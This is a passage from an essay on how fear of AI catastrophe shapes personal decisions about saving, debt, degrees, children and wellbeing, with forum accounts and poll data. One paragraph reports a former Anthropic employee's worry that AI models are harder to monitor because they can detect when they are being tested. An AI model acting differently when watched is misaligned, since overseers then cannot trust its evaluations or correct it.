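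He also gives psychological reasons, which the savings model omits. He writes that living as if there were no tomorrow may be fun for a month but soon feels empty. He adds that people who haven't prepared for a normal future become anxious as it approaches, and find it harder to admit a mistake when doing so would ruin them. In the model, savings bring no benefit for thirty years. If they help a person sleep better this year, that benefit doesn't depend on surviving until retirement, and the person should save more than the table suggests.

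Mowshowitz relies on his own experience and what he has seen in other people, and he allows that people differ. A reader who would not dread having an empty account has less reason to follow his advice.

### Debts, degrees and children

A person who saves too little for three years can usually save more later. Other choices are much harder to reverse, so basing them on a mistaken forecast does more damage.

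Borrowing in the hope of never having to repay is risky, even for someone who thinks catastrophe is likely. At 7.2% interest, a debt doubles in ten years. Someone who sees a 50% chance of catastrophe in that time would therefore expect to repay, on average, what they borrowed. But by their own estimate, they would also have a 50% chance of owing twice that amount, after spending the money and making no plans to return it. At 20%, a common credit card rate, the debt grows about sixfold in ten years, and the average repayment is about three times the loan.

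Mowshowitz adds that a borrower who intends to repay in 2033 has to start preparing now, and so gains very little spending power. He makes an exception for mortgages because they offer long terms, low rates and favourable tax treatment, though he warns that a house ties up money and can make it harder to move.

The financial case for finishing a degree depends heavily on how much of it remains. Suppose a year of study costs $40,000 in fees and lost pay, and a degree raises earnings by a fixed amount for forty years afterwards. Ignoring interest, a student with three years left comes out ahead financially by finishing if the degree adds more than $3,000 a year. At a constant 6.7% annual risk of catastrophe, the student can expect only about 11 years of higher pay, so the degree has to add about $9,900 a year. With one year left, it has to add about $3,100 a year at the same risk, which many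 degrees would exceed.

Automation can affect the value of a degree more than the risk of catastrophe does. If there is no catastrophe but AI eliminates the extra pay for graduates ten years from now, the student with three years left gets only seven years of it. The degree then has to add about $17,000 a year to break even. A student considering a degree should probably spend less time on the probability of catastrophe and more on what graduates in the subject will be doing in 2035.

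A student with a good reason to leave can often take a leave of absence and keep the option to return. Suppose the student has a 40% chance of wanting to return after a year, and returning would then be worth $100,000. The option is worth $40,000 if the world is safe and about $37,300 if the annual risk of catastrophe is 6.7%. A high p(doom) hardly lowers the value of an option that would be used soon. The student's view could also easily change before the leave ends, as 80,000 Hours lengthened its timelines within about a year of reorganising itself around AGI.

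Waiting to have children is partly irreversible. A 27-year-old who waits two years to see how AI develops will probably still have the choice, but a 41-year-old may not. From the parent's own point of view, a high risk of catastrophe is also a reason not to wait. If that risk is a constant 6.7% a year, someone who has a child now can expect 12.6 years with the child over the next thirty. Someone who waits five years can expect 8.4, a third less. Without the risk, the same wait would reduce that time by only a sixth.

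A decision about having a child must also consider the child's interests. If the risk of catastrophe is a constant 50% per decade, a child born today has a 29% chance of reaching eighteen, compared with 98% if the risk is 10% per century. Mowshowitz says he would much rather exist for a while than never exist, and that children make their parents' world better even if the world then ends. He would consider different advice only for a few people who are uniquely placed to help with AI risk, and tells the reader that "yours is not one of them." Some would-be parents will disagree that a short childhood is better than none, and calculations about their own wellbeing can't settle that question. Those who agree with him have no reason to postpone having children until p(doom) falls. Mowshowitz would not hide the danger from his own children, but he sees no use in telling them that they may not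 get to grow up.

### Lowering the number or setting it aside

One contributor to the EA Forum argued that AI risk shouldn't completely change most people's plans. The contributor took the philosopher Toby Ord's estimate of about a 10% chance of an AI existential catastrophe this century and divided it by five, because forecasts about the distant future are so unreliable. The resulting 2% is slightly higher than an American's lifetime chance of dying from an opioid overdose (about 1.5%) and far lower than the chance of dying from cancer (about 14%). The contributor knew people who had died of overdoses, but still thought it would have been unreasonable for their parents to worry about addiction when deciding whether to have a child.

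One reader fairly complained that they had expected an argument that plans should stay much the same even if the risk is high, but found an argument that the risk is low. In the savings model, dividing the risk by five makes almost no difference to someone who starts at 10% per century, because they should save 49% of their income anyway. But it raises savings from 11% to 42% for someone who starts with a 50% chance of catastrophe within ten years. That person would need a strong reason to divide by five, and the world's unpredictability isn't one, because surprises can also make a catastrophe more likely.

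Boaz Barak, a Harvard computer scientist who works on alignment at OpenAI, wrote *You will be OK* to reassure young LessWrong readers. Without disputing how likely doom is, he argues that people facing a probability X of a doom they can't control should concentrate on the remaining 1 − X instead of constantly worrying. Americans and Russians grew up under the threat of nuclear war and still went about their lives. Where people do have some control, as with road accidents, he argues that they should take sensible precautions, such as wearing a seatbelt, and then stop thinking about the risk.

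Many readers objected to the title. On 1 January 2026, Barak added a note explaining that he was predicting AI would most likely improve life enormously for most people, not that every reader would be fine. He proposed that readers go about their days assuming they will be OK. One reader liked the note but argued that bad outcomes are still worth thinking about when a good one is likely. The reader pointed out that people wear seatbelts and avoid smoking even though most would survive otherwise, and put the threshold for ignoring a danger well below 1%. Barak replied that he had recommended precautions wherever people have some control, which the reader admitted to having missed.

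The younger readers were harder to satisfy because many worried about work as well as extinction. One said the honest answer to students who ask what to study is "I don't know", except that entry-level software jobs look like a bad bet. In 2023, Mowshowitz had recommended learning to code. Another reader, who works at Soares's institute, said that young people were reacting to the uncertainty itself, because experts disagree too widely for anyone to simply follow their advice and most people can't afford to hedge against every possible future. A third compared Barak, who has savings and a well-paid job at an AI company, to someone on a hill who tells villagers on the beach, as a tsunami approaches, that they will be fine.

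Barak replied that no hill is high enough to protect anyone from extinction, but agreed that he was in a much more comfortable position than students when it came to jobs. He accepted that he had addressed only part of what worries people, "and maybe not the most important part." His advice works better for extinction, which a young person can do little to prevent or prepare for, than for unemployment, where what they study, how much they save and which city they live in could make a real difference.

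A person can stop worrying about extinction and still need to account for the risk when planning. A reader who had worked with hospice patients thought it reasonable for someone who sees a high risk of doom to put family ahead of career for a while. If people planned only for the futures in which they survive, everyone in the savings model would save 50% of their income, whatever the risk. That is too much for someone with a 12.5% chance of retiring, because they would give up spending in every future and benefit from the savings in only one out of eight.

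How much the risk should affect a choice depends on how long a person has to wait for the benefits. Retirement savings, long professional training and years of overwork for a distant promotion require sacrifices now for benefits decades later, so whether they are worthwhile depends heavily on the risk. Exercise, sleep, friendship and an emergency fund bring benefits within weeks or months and make sense at almost any p(doom). The risk also makes no difference when a person compares two plans with the same timing, such as two pension funds or two degrees of equal length, unless one would do better in a world transformed by AI.

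### Living as if ten years were left

Some people think a short horizon should change much more than a savings rate. In another EA Forum post, a philosopher who expects AI to bring either abundance or ruin within about a decade recommends a life of urgency and intense focus, with less time for pubs and weddings. A reader who tries to live as if only five years remained drew nearly the opposite conclusion. The reader's list included having children, flying to see friends as though each visit might be the last, and offering to pay for friends and family to come and stay. The reader argued that good everyday experiences matter more if there isn't much life left.

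The philosopher and the reader seem to roughly agree about timelines. The philosopher cares most about large questions and finds much social life dull, while the reader thinks everyday life is what makes the large questions worth caring about. A short horizon is a reason to do more of what one values most, and both are doing that. Another reader, who had experienced mania, warned that constant urgency, long hours and a sense of special importance can closely resemble it. People prone to mania have reason to avoid the philosopher's approach, whatever they think of AI.

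Mowshowitz supports a smaller change, which is to do the most important things on a bucket list early and give fun a somewhat higher priority, without reorganising daily life around it. Denkenberger doubts that even this makes sense for people who expect AI to go well, because most things on the list would become easier and cheaper if it did. He would rather they donated the money.

Whether to do something now or wait can depend on what it is. Someone who wants to see Antarctica might reasonably wait if they think AI will probably make them rich, and go soon if they think it will probably kill them. But an elderly parent may die before AI makes anything cheaper. Someone who puts the chance of AI catastrophe at 1% already has good reason to book a trip to see that parent, and a higher estimate makes the trip only slightly more urgent.

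## First-person accounts of lives reorganised around AI risk

Many people have publicly described how fear of AI changed their lives. A few gave up something they can't easily get back, while others made smaller changes or mostly describe a change of mood.

### Giving up a pension, a degree or a job

Nate Soares left Google in 2014 to join the Machine Intelligence Research Institute. He said that he doesn't currently save for retirement. Gioino reported that Soares still has the 401(k), an American workplace retirement account, that he opened at Google but hasn't paid into it for about ten years, though people can't normally contribute to a former employer's plan anyway. If he is wrong about AI, the lack of savings will hurt him mainly in old age, so ten years without a catastrophe don't show that he made a mistake. He also said that he does everything he can to prevent the catastrophe and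 doesn't think it is inevitable.

Alice Blair enrolled at MIT in 2023 and left because she feared AI might kill her before she could graduate. She would normally have finished in 2027, six years before the median AI safety leader expects AGI. She seems to have had another reason to leave. According to Landymore's *MIT Student Drops Out Because She Says AGI Will Kill Everyone*, she had hoped to meet people who wanted to make AI safe, and was apparently disappointed. She now works as a technical writer at the Center for AI Safety and has no plans to go back. Someone who didn't fear an early death might have left for the same job.

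Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic in September 2026 after four months, forfeiting his equity because employees must stay six months to keep any, as Mills (2026) reported in *Scoop*. (The headline of Fortune's *Gambling with our lives* (2026) gives him three years "at the lab", which may include his time at OpenAI.) Coxon pointed out that he no longer stood to gain from a higher Anthropic valuation. This makes his warning more credible, although he still owns equity in OpenAI, one of Anthropic's main competitors.

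Coxon told Mills that he hadn't seen Anthropic compromise on safety to keep up with other companies. He worried that it would later, because a company under pressure to race has to cut corners. AI models were also improving quickly and becoming harder to monitor, partly because they can now detect when people are testing them. He resigned over what he expected to happen, and his former colleagues could share his fears and still think they should stay.

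A day or two before resigning, Coxon contacted Soares, who suggested that he consider organising his colleagues instead. Coxon's resignation post had more than 115 million views by the time Mills interviewed him. No colleague inside the company could have reached so many people, but nobody knows whether the attention has made a catastrophe less likely. Coxon could also resign only once, while an employee who stays can keep raising objections.

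A medical student changed direction more slowly, as a friend described in an essay for the magazine The Point a few months after FTX collapsed. The student had studied physics and mathematics, then chosen medicine as a better way to help people. Someone persuaded him to leave his medical degree and do research on pandemic prevention and AI. When the friend called him, he was in Berkeley, California, and had come to believe that AI had roughly a 10% chance of causing human extinction within ten years. He was considering not saving for retirement, though in the savings model described earlier, a constant risk of that size would lower his savings only from 50% of income to 42%.

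The friend found it hard to believe that AI threatened humanity's existence, and disliked the way many people argued for it. But the former medical student knew far more about AI and had often been right when the two disagreed, so the friend decided to take the danger more seriously. The student had based his own 10% estimate partly on conversations with AI researchers. Trusting well-informed people is reasonable, but if each person in a circle of friends raises their estimate because the others are worried, they can count the same evidence several times.

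A Londoner who had worked in government told another story about pensions in an EA Forum post on how they came to worry about AI. At a party in the summer of 2022, an AI safety researcher cheerfully explained that nobody at his workplace took more than the minimum possible pension, despite the government's incentives, because they all doubted they would need it. Over the next few weeks, the Londoner wondered whether to pay less into their own.

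Readers replied that they still contributed to their pensions. One disagreed. After Google announced its Gemini 1.5 model and OpenAI its video generator Sora in early 2024, this reader felt certain enough about the future to regret any money they had put into a pension. Their expected date for powerful AI had hardly changed, but they no longer thought it might arrive much later.

### Smaller changes

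In about 2022, someone asked the readers of LessWrong *How do AI timelines affect how you live your life?* The question was about personal decisions and left altruism aside, so the answers seldom mention working longer hours. Many people had become less cautious. One asked out their crushes, which "worked out well". Another had accepted a much worse quality of life for years in order to retire early, and now spent more freely. (That person had also taken time off during the pandemic and discovered that they didn't like being out of work, which would be a good reason to stop saving for early retirement whatever happens with AI.)

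A third person thought they had a decent chance of dying within ten years, and found this very motivating. They got back together with a partner of about ten years, gave more to charity, did more for animals, and learned to write the kind of software that had interested them for years. They could have done any of this before, and a birthday or a health scare might have had the same effect.

A recently qualified doctor in India used the same forecasts to plan more carefully. The doctor thought they would more likely than not die before turning 50, but they couldn't contribute to the technical work and saw no point in preparing for extinction. So they prepared for a slower future in which AI took people's jobs first. They preferred specialties such as psychiatry, where patients want human contact, to radiology or surgery. They also avoided training that would take more than ten years and hoped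 to become a citizen of a richer country within seven. They still intended to marry and have children.

One person in the discussion had considered giving up a plan to earn money, retire early and then do something useful for AI safety. They kept to it because savings made them less anxious and because they had begun to think that an ordinary job keeps a person grounded. But they were planning a trip to Thailand that they had always wanted to take, and they had stopped worrying about dying from Covid or in a car accident. If AI is likely to kill you in twenty years anyway, dying in a car accident now means losing fewer years of life, but you could still lose all twenty.

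### Losing the right to rest

People in that discussion seldom described AI forecasts as a source of guilt, but Anna Salamon had met many who did. She helped to found the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR), which runs workshops on reasoning. Over twelve years she had talked with "small hundreds" of people who were coming to believe that AI might soon transform or end the world. In *Reality-Revealing and Reality-Masking Puzzles* (2020), she guessed that this change in belief was often more disruptive than losing a childhood religion.

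Some of these people stopped believing they were entitled to sleep, free time or a little spending money. They had been happy to buy an occasional hot cocoa when they knew of nothing important to do with the money. Now they wondered whether to give up cocoa or agonise over each cup, and whether buying one meant they didn't care. Others found it hard to enjoy being with friends. A person might go to the beach because "avoid burnout" was on their to-do list, and then be unable to relax. Susan Wolf expected something like this to happen to people who allow themselves pleasures only when these serve the general good.

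In a comment on Salamon's post, Ben Pace said he recognised much of this from university. He recalled wanting to see only people who cared about existential risk, even if he had little in common with them. For about six months he began each meeting by listing 10 to 15 possible topics and trying to rank them by how useful they would be to discuss. Many people found this so tiring that they stopped wanting to meet him. He also couldn't talk to his mother about politics, because she didn't reason from first principles in the way he wanted.

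On his twentieth birthday, Pace gave ten friends a half-hour PowerPoint presentation on his life plan. About a week later he noticed that it covered how to judge a plan but not how to come up with one. He had taken a plan other people talked about, publishing machine learning papers, and it turned out to suit him very badly.

Pace nevertheless thinks the process was worth it. He says that trying to improve his thinking and work on important goals made him more honest and capable, gave his life more meaning, and led to his strongest friendships ever. He calls the difficulties "transitional". When Salamon asked what had caused them, he said he wasn't sure, but among other things he mentioned a constant fear of doing badly at university, which he thought his career depended on. He relaxed once he realised that people who already trusted him would give him work whatever his grades were. A student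 with no interest in AI could have had the same fear and much the same tunnel vision.

Kaj Sotala had also stopped believing that he had a right to rest, but he traced this to guilt and a sense of worthlessness that predated his interest in AI. When suicidal friends turned to him for help, he had also asked what right he had to rest when someone else was so much worse off. Arguments about the fate of humanity gave him more reasons to feel this way. He got some relief from rejecting extreme forms of consequentialism, since no human can ever do enough to satisfy them, but he recovered more fully only when he dealt with the guilt and sense of worthlessness.

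Sotala suspects that people with such feelings are especially likely to join communities that promise a correct way to think and act. If so, Salamon would have met more of them than she would have in the general population, which would make AI look more harmful to people's peace of mind than it is. But an argument that seems to confirm a person's old sense of guilt can still leave them worse off.

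Zvi Mowshowitz thought that coming to fear AI was closer to acquiring a religion than to losing one, though he added that concern about AI isn't actually a religion. Someone who stops believing in God has no obvious reason to give up hot cocoa, but a new believer might easily decide that they should. People who come to fear AI have found something enormously important that they think they can influence, so everything else begins to seem worth sacrificing. Pace replied that losing confidence in civilisation's ability to cope did feel to him like losing faith, because a person can no longer assume that someone will catch them if they fall.

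Both seem right about different people, who may need different kinds of help. A person who has lost their confidence that things will be all right may need a new source of security, such as the trust Pace found among his colleagues, while someone who has acquired an all-important purpose needs a reason to limit what they give up for it. Mowshowitz said he had met many people who thought it right to put ordinary life aside and blamed others for not doing so. He regarded the loss of ordinary hobbies, desires and moral values as damage that the community was causing and should try to prevent.

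Another commenter, who posts as rosehadshar, had gone through the cycle twice. Their partner had argued them into effective altruism, and they took a job they really didn't like and spent much of their free time organising for a cause that didn't excite them. Reading D. H. Lawrence's *Women in Love* convinced them that life was too short to be miserable, so they stopped. Later they accepted that they did want to improve the world, and went to work on the long-term future. When they deliberately began to take this work more seriously, they thought that knowing the risk would protect them, but they became exhausted and very unhappy before going back to working nine to five.

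The commenter was starting to care again when they wrote this. They thought pushing a little harder in either period would have done them much more damage, and they were glad they had given up early. They were also glad they had never stopped reading novels, a habit that had made them feel out of place among people who worked on AI safety.

### Fear as a habit

Soon after FTX collapsed, a LessWrong contributor who had been through severe depression in the same community offered readers a way out of their terror about AI. The contributor accepted that the arguments for AI risk might be entirely correct, but claimed that many people's terror came from something else and that they were caught in a habit resembling addiction.

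On this account, a person starts with a feeling too painful to bear, often much older than their interest in AI. Thinking hard about how the world might end distracts them from it, much as alcohol might. Their body responds to these thoughts as though an attacker were in the room, which makes the danger seem more immediate and gives them more to think about. The original pain remains, so they have to keep distracting themselves. They may feel thrilled to be part of something so important, or collapse in despair, and they frighten other people, who get caught up in the same way.

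The contributor concluded that people in this state make bad decisions about AI and make matters worse by trying harder. The contributor's proposed remedy is to notice when the thoughts return, pause to pay attention to one's breathing and bodily sensations for a few seconds, and then carry on. People who do this patiently should gradually become able to face the fear underneath, and can then work on AI if they still want to.

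Several readers recognised themselves. One, who still thought AI might kill everyone, said the advice would have been tremendously good for their own wellbeing and for their effect on the world. Another had spent a great deal of time brooding over AI strategy as an escape, and found that being able to stop was an important step towards making progress. Looking inward had seldom been enough for this reader, who first needed to become more secure socially because much of their standing depended on being someone who worried about AI.

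Others said the post didn't describe them. One thought AGI was likely to wipe out humanity but felt none of the terror described. Another simply didn't want the people they loved to die. A third sometimes worried about not being frightened enough, and tried picturing the catastrophe to check whether they really believed in it. They felt a calm sadness and no panic. The contributor told one of these readers that the post wasn't meant for people like them. That is fair, but the contributor had written that anyone who felt stressed about AI risk was hallucinating, which is a claim about many people they had never met.

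The contributor also offered a general test. If your body is in a state of emergency but your survival doesn't depend on what you do in the next few minutes, you aren't seeing reality accurately. One reader replied with the example of being locked in a room where you will die of thirst in a few days. The door has a five-digit code, and trying all 100,000 combinations at one a second would take almost 28 hours. No particular minute is decisive, yet you are in real danger and should start at once. Someone else objected that a pounding heart wouldn't help, because it prepares the body for a fight and makes it harder to work through the numbers steadily. This objection supports the practical advice but not the test, since a person can see a danger clearly and still react to it in an unhelpful way.

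Critics also complained that someone could use the argument to dismiss any concern, even a passion for a baseball team. The contributor attributed the need to ask about the real AI problem to the addiction, but if a reader's objections count as symptoms, no reader can show that the theory is wrong about them. Whether fear distorts a person's judgement is also a separate question from whether AI is dangerous. Someone could follow the advice, become perfectly calm, look at the evidence again, and still have a p(doom) of 30%.

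Someone else objected to the advice to calm down first, though they agreed that fear often leads to bad decisions. They thought that people can work while still dealing with their emotions, and that nearly all good work in history had been done that way. Another person warned that working through one's past can also become endless. The contributor denied wanting people to heal completely before working on AI, but still thought there was basically no point in working on it until they could recognise this one habit and stop it from steering them.

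One reader suggested having two groups work on the same research problem, one feeling doomed and the other calm, to see which made more progress. That would test the claim about bad decisions far better than people's memories can. Someone who leaves a frightened circle usually changes their friends, work and routine as well, so they can't easily tell which change improved their thinking.

### Growing up with short timelines

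In December 2025, a student about to turn 20 wrote on LessWrong that they did not know whether they would live into their thirties. Over one semester, Anthropic's AI model Claude had gone from being unable to do the student's homework to solving it easily. The student could now build software in minutes that they once could not have built at all, and felt limited only by willpower. They had stopped attending lectures because they could no longer justify the time, and spent most of each day in a research building instead.

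The student felt that acting was extremely urgent, but also that almost certainly nothing they did would matter. For months, the sight of a leaf or a lit building had made them cry, because they didn't want a world with such things in it to end. They now cried less and hugged people for longer, but still felt "incredibly lonely". People asked how they were holding up, but also told them they looked much happier than they had in months. The student later told worried readers that the post had come out gloomier than intended. They said they were fairly happy on most days and had already planned what to give up if they began to burn out.

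Several readers felt much the same. One, who said they were 15, wasn't sure they would have a normal time at high school, let alone university. A final-year university student had tried to escape thoughts of the future through romance, which led to their most depressing Christmas so far. But another reader, about to turn 20, was thrilled to be alive at such a time, even if only a few years remained. This reader thought that a major catastrophe was quite likely but that AI would almost certainly not kill every human, which may partly explain the difference in mood.

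Two readers slightly older than the student had felt worse and recovered. A 24-year-old had spent nearly a year burned out, crying at night, after reading a pessimistic essay by Yudkowsky at 21. They now worked on AI safety and found it deeply rewarding. A 21-year-old had become depressed and, after a break-up, seen how their depression affected the people they loved most. Meditation, coaching and a lot of experimenting had helped, and the 21-year-old now felt more ambitious and more effective than when they were frightened. They advised the student to learn how to stay calm from people who were good at it, and did not count Yudkowsky among those people.

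Older readers disagreed about whether any of this was new. Some remembered growing up with the threat of nuclear war, and one thought that being 20 had always felt rather like this. A 35-year-old reader had assumed that young people would find rapid change normal because they had known nothing else, but changed their mind after reading the post. Someone in their forties had been interested in the same ideas for about two decades and had seen many fellow activists burn out. This reader thought they had avoided burnout by deliberately making only a half-hearted effort, helping only when it was easy and fun.

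Giving up lectures could harm the student later, and a part-time professor who replied hoped they would go back to some. The professor thought clever people can read advanced material and believe they understand it when they have skipped the foundations and problem sets. Foundations matter for AI safety too, as they did for the student organiser who regretted not taking more statistics. The professor also thought it "extremely likely" that the student would live through their thirties and forties, and another reader asked for a number.

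### Relief through action

Another LessWrong contributor had coped with the thought of AI for years by finding reasons that language models would never become superintelligent. When those reasons stopped convincing them, they began having nightmares about dying within five years and asked other readers how to avoid going insane.

The longest answer came from a volunteer for PauseAI, which campaigns for a halt to the development of the most powerful AI. The volunteer had become more and more anxious over about a year from March 2023. They gave money and helped online but knew they were holding back, and one evening they broke down sobbing in the shower. They decided to do whatever seemed most useful, even if they hated it, and started a local group on their own in Phoenix, Arizona. Because they were shy, they began by handing out leaflets. The volunteer expected mockery, but almost everyone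 was kind, and the leafleting was even fun.

The volunteer went on to speak to politicians. After one meeting, a state representative drafted and introduced a bill on AI transparency. The volunteer still thinks it more likely than not that everyone will die soon, but no longer feels anxious about that. They now feel anxious about presentations and talking to strangers, and say, "I am anxious when I take action and depressed when I don't." They tell new volunteers that action is the antidote to anxiety, and that anyone in crisis should focus on getting well first, because other people will continue the work in the meantime.

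Someone else had responded to the same fear about three years earlier by turning their attention to other things, which helped. When they recently decided to act, the fear returned more vividly. Meeting calm and determined people at a PauseAI conference, and inviting friends home to talk about the subject, kept them from despair. Their later relief may have come from company as much as from campaigning. Pace and the student turning 20 had also been lonely.

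Other people felt better doing nothing. One reader compared their fatalism to the peace some people find after a terminal diagnosis. They thought it was crueller to have an illness that will probably kill you but that you can still fight. Another said that Yudkowsky's pessimistic post of April 2022 had been a huge shock, but that after almost exactly 18 months its message had come to feel like an ordinary fact about the world. They didn't credit the change to any particular activity. If fear often fades by itself, some people will have taken up campaigning, meditation or a new job just before they would have felt better anyway.

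### How common this is, and what causes it

A reader who knew nobody in the field responded to the argument about addiction by asking how bad things were, and whether people at AI safety organisations were having breakdowns over this. Collecting more stories wouldn't settle that. Salamon talked with "small hundreds" of people but didn't count how many lost sleep or friends. People who took up AI safety and carried on much as before have little to write about, so the forums may make distress look more common than it is. But some of those who suffered most may have left the forums without writing about it, which would make distress look less common.

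The Londoner who had wondered about their pension found it hard to explain even their own feelings. By February 2023 they woke most mornings with a vague sense of doom, and would look out over the rooftops of East London and imagine swarms of killer drones. They had been reading post after post about AI, but it was also dark and cold, they had always tended to be anxious, and they hadn't yet found funding for the project that paid their wages.

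In the spring of 2021, the Londoner talked to a doctoral student in machine learning who was convinced that AI would kill him. Nobody in the student's laboratory took the idea seriously, and he felt lonely and "a bit crazy". The Londoner wondered whether the pandemic lockdowns were more to blame than AI. When they met again a year later, the student had left the doctorate and felt much better, though he still thought AI would probably kill him. So a person can feel better without changing their mind about the danger, but it is unclear whether the student improved because he had left the laboratory or because the lockdowns had ended.

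## What surveys and programme records show

Personal stories can't show how many people reorganise their lives around AI risk. Pollsters have measured fear of AI fairly often, but they have seldom asked frightened people what they did in response. When they ask about changed plans, they usually mean plans for work or study in an economy with more AI.

### How many people are worried

In October 2025, YouGov asked 1,770 American adults for Yahoo News how likely AI was to destroy humanity, and 53% said somewhat or very likely, according to SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026). The magazine The Argument polled 3,008 registered voters between 29 May and 3 June 2026, and its *25% of voters think AI could end humanity and don't care* (2026) reported that only 27% thought AI was likely to drive humanity extinct. Four months later, Quinnipiac University Poll's *The Age Of Artificial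 Intelligence* (2026) reported that 73% of adults were worried, with slightly more than half of them "very" concerned.

The results probably differ because the pollsters asked different questions, not because fear halved and then nearly tripled within a year. Quinnipiac asked whether people were concerned that future AI could threaten human survival. A person who puts the chance at 2% can be very concerned about that, but shouldn't call extinction likely. "Destroying humanity" is vaguer than extinction, and some people may have taken it to mean the collapse of civilisation. None of the three results gives a probability or a date, so nobody can turn them into a p(doom).

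The news may also have influenced responses. Quinnipiac published its poll on 30 September 2026, after warnings about rogue AI agents and in the same month that Coxon resigned from Anthropic. Two weeks earlier, *Poll Shows 63% of Americans Fear AI Could End Humanity* (Common Dreams, 2026) had also reported a majority, as had *The Majority of Americans Are Now Terrified of AI* (Landymore, 2026), which covered a Politico poll.

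Politics also seems to affect the answers. In 2023, 42% of liberals and 45% of conservatives were concerned about AI ending humanity, according to YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity*. The liberal figure has since risen to 61%, while the conservative figure is 44%. Both groups have seen the same technology improve, so that improvement alone doesn't explain why only liberals became more worried.

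Many people who fear for human survival may be thinking of humans misusing AI rather than an AI that escapes control. In a Quinnipiac poll, 52% were more worried about humans using AI to harm humanity, and 33% were more worried about autonomous AI agents.

### The gap between worry and action

In The Argument's poll, 6% of voters put AI among their two most important issues. About 2% of voters both thought extinction likely and ranked AI that high, while 25% thought extinction likely but left AI out of their top two. Roughly 7% of those who expected extinction therefore gave AI a top ranking, compared with between 5% and 6% of everyone else, and rounding may account for the difference. Voters who thought AI would probably kill everyone were hardly more likely than others to treat it as a leading political issue.

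Lakshya Jain, who runs the magazine's political polling, and Kobe Yank-Jacobs argued that the danger stays theoretical for people until it affects their own lives. This is plausible, but the claim in the magazine's headline that these voters don't care is too strong. A person who can't pay the rent may put housing and prices first and still care about extinction.

Some of the worry that surveys record also comes from asking about AI directly. When pollsters asked British adults to name, without prompting, the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next hundred years, about 9% included AI and 58% included climate change. Someone who had hardly thought about AI before the interview can still answer "somewhat likely" when a pollster raises it, and has no reason to change jobs afterwards.

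People can fear AI and still use it without being inconsistent, because one person's chatbot-drafted emails make no noticeable difference to the risk. In the Yahoo News poll, 85% of those who had used chatbots found them at least somewhat helpful. SmarterArticles, however, finds it strange that people read a warning about extinction and then ask a chatbot to draft an email.

Very few people who worry about AI catastrophe work on preventing it. Todd estimated that fewer than 10,000 people worldwide do so full-time. The United States has roughly 260 million adults. If half of them think AI will probably destroy humanity, fewer than one in 10,000 of that half works full-time on preventing it, even if every such worker is American. Single-minded focus is therefore an extremely rare response to the belief, though this doesn't show that the others are insincere, since most of them could do little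 about the problem professionally.

### What people have changed because of AI

Pollsters have asked students about changed plans more than they have asked any other group. In October 2025, Gallup and the Lumina Foundation surveyed 3,801 American students aged 18 to 59, and 16% said they had already changed their major or field of study because of AI. Axios' *AI is making college students change majors* (2026) reports that 47% had given at least a fair amount of thought to changing, including 60% of men, 38% of women and 70% of technology students. If everyone who changed had first thought about it seriously, about one in three of those who considered a change went through with it. So many people who worry do not act, even when the threat is to their own salary and they can respond by filing a form with the registrar.

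In other surveys, the share of students who have changed their career plans because of AI ranges from 13% to nearly a third. The British figure was 13%, up from 10% a year earlier, in a survey of 710 people covered in Times Higher Education's *Most employers have no plans to replace graduate roles with AI*. The Harvard Crimson reported about one in five among Harvard's class of 2026. The highest figure, nearly a third, comes from a CNBC and SurveyMonkey poll cited in Stillman's (2026) *Nearly 1 in 3 College Students Are Changing Careers Over AI*. SurveyMonkey (2026) mentions changes to the skills people are learning and the companies they are aiming for, as well as to jobs and industries. If the students' figure includes changes as small as a new skill or target company, it isn't comparable with Gallup's.

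These surveys probably overstate the change among students in general. Gallup recruited from an opt-in online panel, which has no response rate in the usual sense, and students who care about AI are more likely to answer questions about it.

The students were reacting to the job market, and some may have reacted too early. The 30 employers in the British survey described much smaller changes to entry-level jobs than students feared. *Impacts of AI in Higher Education* (Sacerdote and Parris-Bacon, 2026) reports that 84% of Dartmouth students who responded thought AI was changing the jobs in their intended field rather than eliminating them.

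Prior (2026), in *One In Seven American Parents Has Already Slashed College Savings*, cites research by the finance company Intuit Credit Karma in which 15% of parents had cut their college savings and 27% were rethinking their targets. The parents who cut back doubted that a degree would be worth its cost, which is a different worry from doubting that their child will live to start one. Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, told a mother of children aged four and five that she should "probably not" bother saving for college. Shaan Patel, who founded a tutoring company, objected that savings keep a child's choices open. Patel seems right as long as the parents could use the money for something else if the child never enrolled.

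*AI-related job-loss fears up sharply, more workers expect to save less* (2026), from the Federal Reserve Bank of Boston, reports that fear of losing a job to AI rose sharply between December 2024 and December 2025. The worried workers expected to save less in the coming year, although such fear might seem a reason to save more. The findings come from questions the bank's researchers added to a nationally representative survey with a panel of about 1,300 household heads. *How Concerns about Artificial Intelligence and Affordability Have Affected Workers' Expectations* suggests that the relationship may depend on workers' circumstances. People with low pay may both fear for their jobs and have no money left to save, which would produce the result even if fear itself had no effect on saving.

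The evidence that people have changed their retirement plans is weaker. After Musk said that saving for retirement would become irrelevant, Business Insider asked its newsletter readers whether they would stop saving. *Trust AI enough to bet your retirement* reports that about 200 replied, and 6% said they would let AI take care of the future. Readers who answer a finance question in a business newsletter are probably keener savers than most people.

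No large poll appears to have measured whether fear of extinction has led people to stop saving, leave a degree or decide against children. The figures above don't show this either, because a student can switch from computer science to nursing out of concern about jobs alone.

### People closer to the subject

In April 2024, Hirabayashi, Jain and colleagues sent a questionnaire to every Harvard undergraduate for their *Harvard Undergraduate Survey on Generative AI* (2024). About 40% of respondents agreed that reducing the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. But when students described their biggest concerns in their own words, 44 answers were about job loss and only 9 were about extinction. About 55% said AI had changed how they thought about their future careers, and 20% said it had influenced their choice of courses.

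Only 326 students replied, about 5% of the college, and the researchers discarded 53 responses because the students failed a reading check. Computer science students were over-represented and social science students under-represented. Members of Harvard's AI safety student group helped write the survey, so students who knew them may have been more willing to answer. All of this would tend to inflate concern about extinction, which makes the 9 answers more striking. The answers are also more than two years old, and models have improved greatly since.

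Concern can rise quickly when people hear the argument in person. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* compares answers from 89 people before and after a talk by Nate Soares at Harvard in March 2026. Their median estimate of the probability of extinction or severe disempowerment if AI companies proceed largely unimpeded rose from about 50% to about 70%. People picked from ranges, which exaggerates the jump in the median, and the mean rose by only 6 percentage points. Among the 15 who knew little about the subject, 60% raised their estimate and nobody lowered it. Of the 10 who called themselves experts, two lowered their estimate and none raised it.

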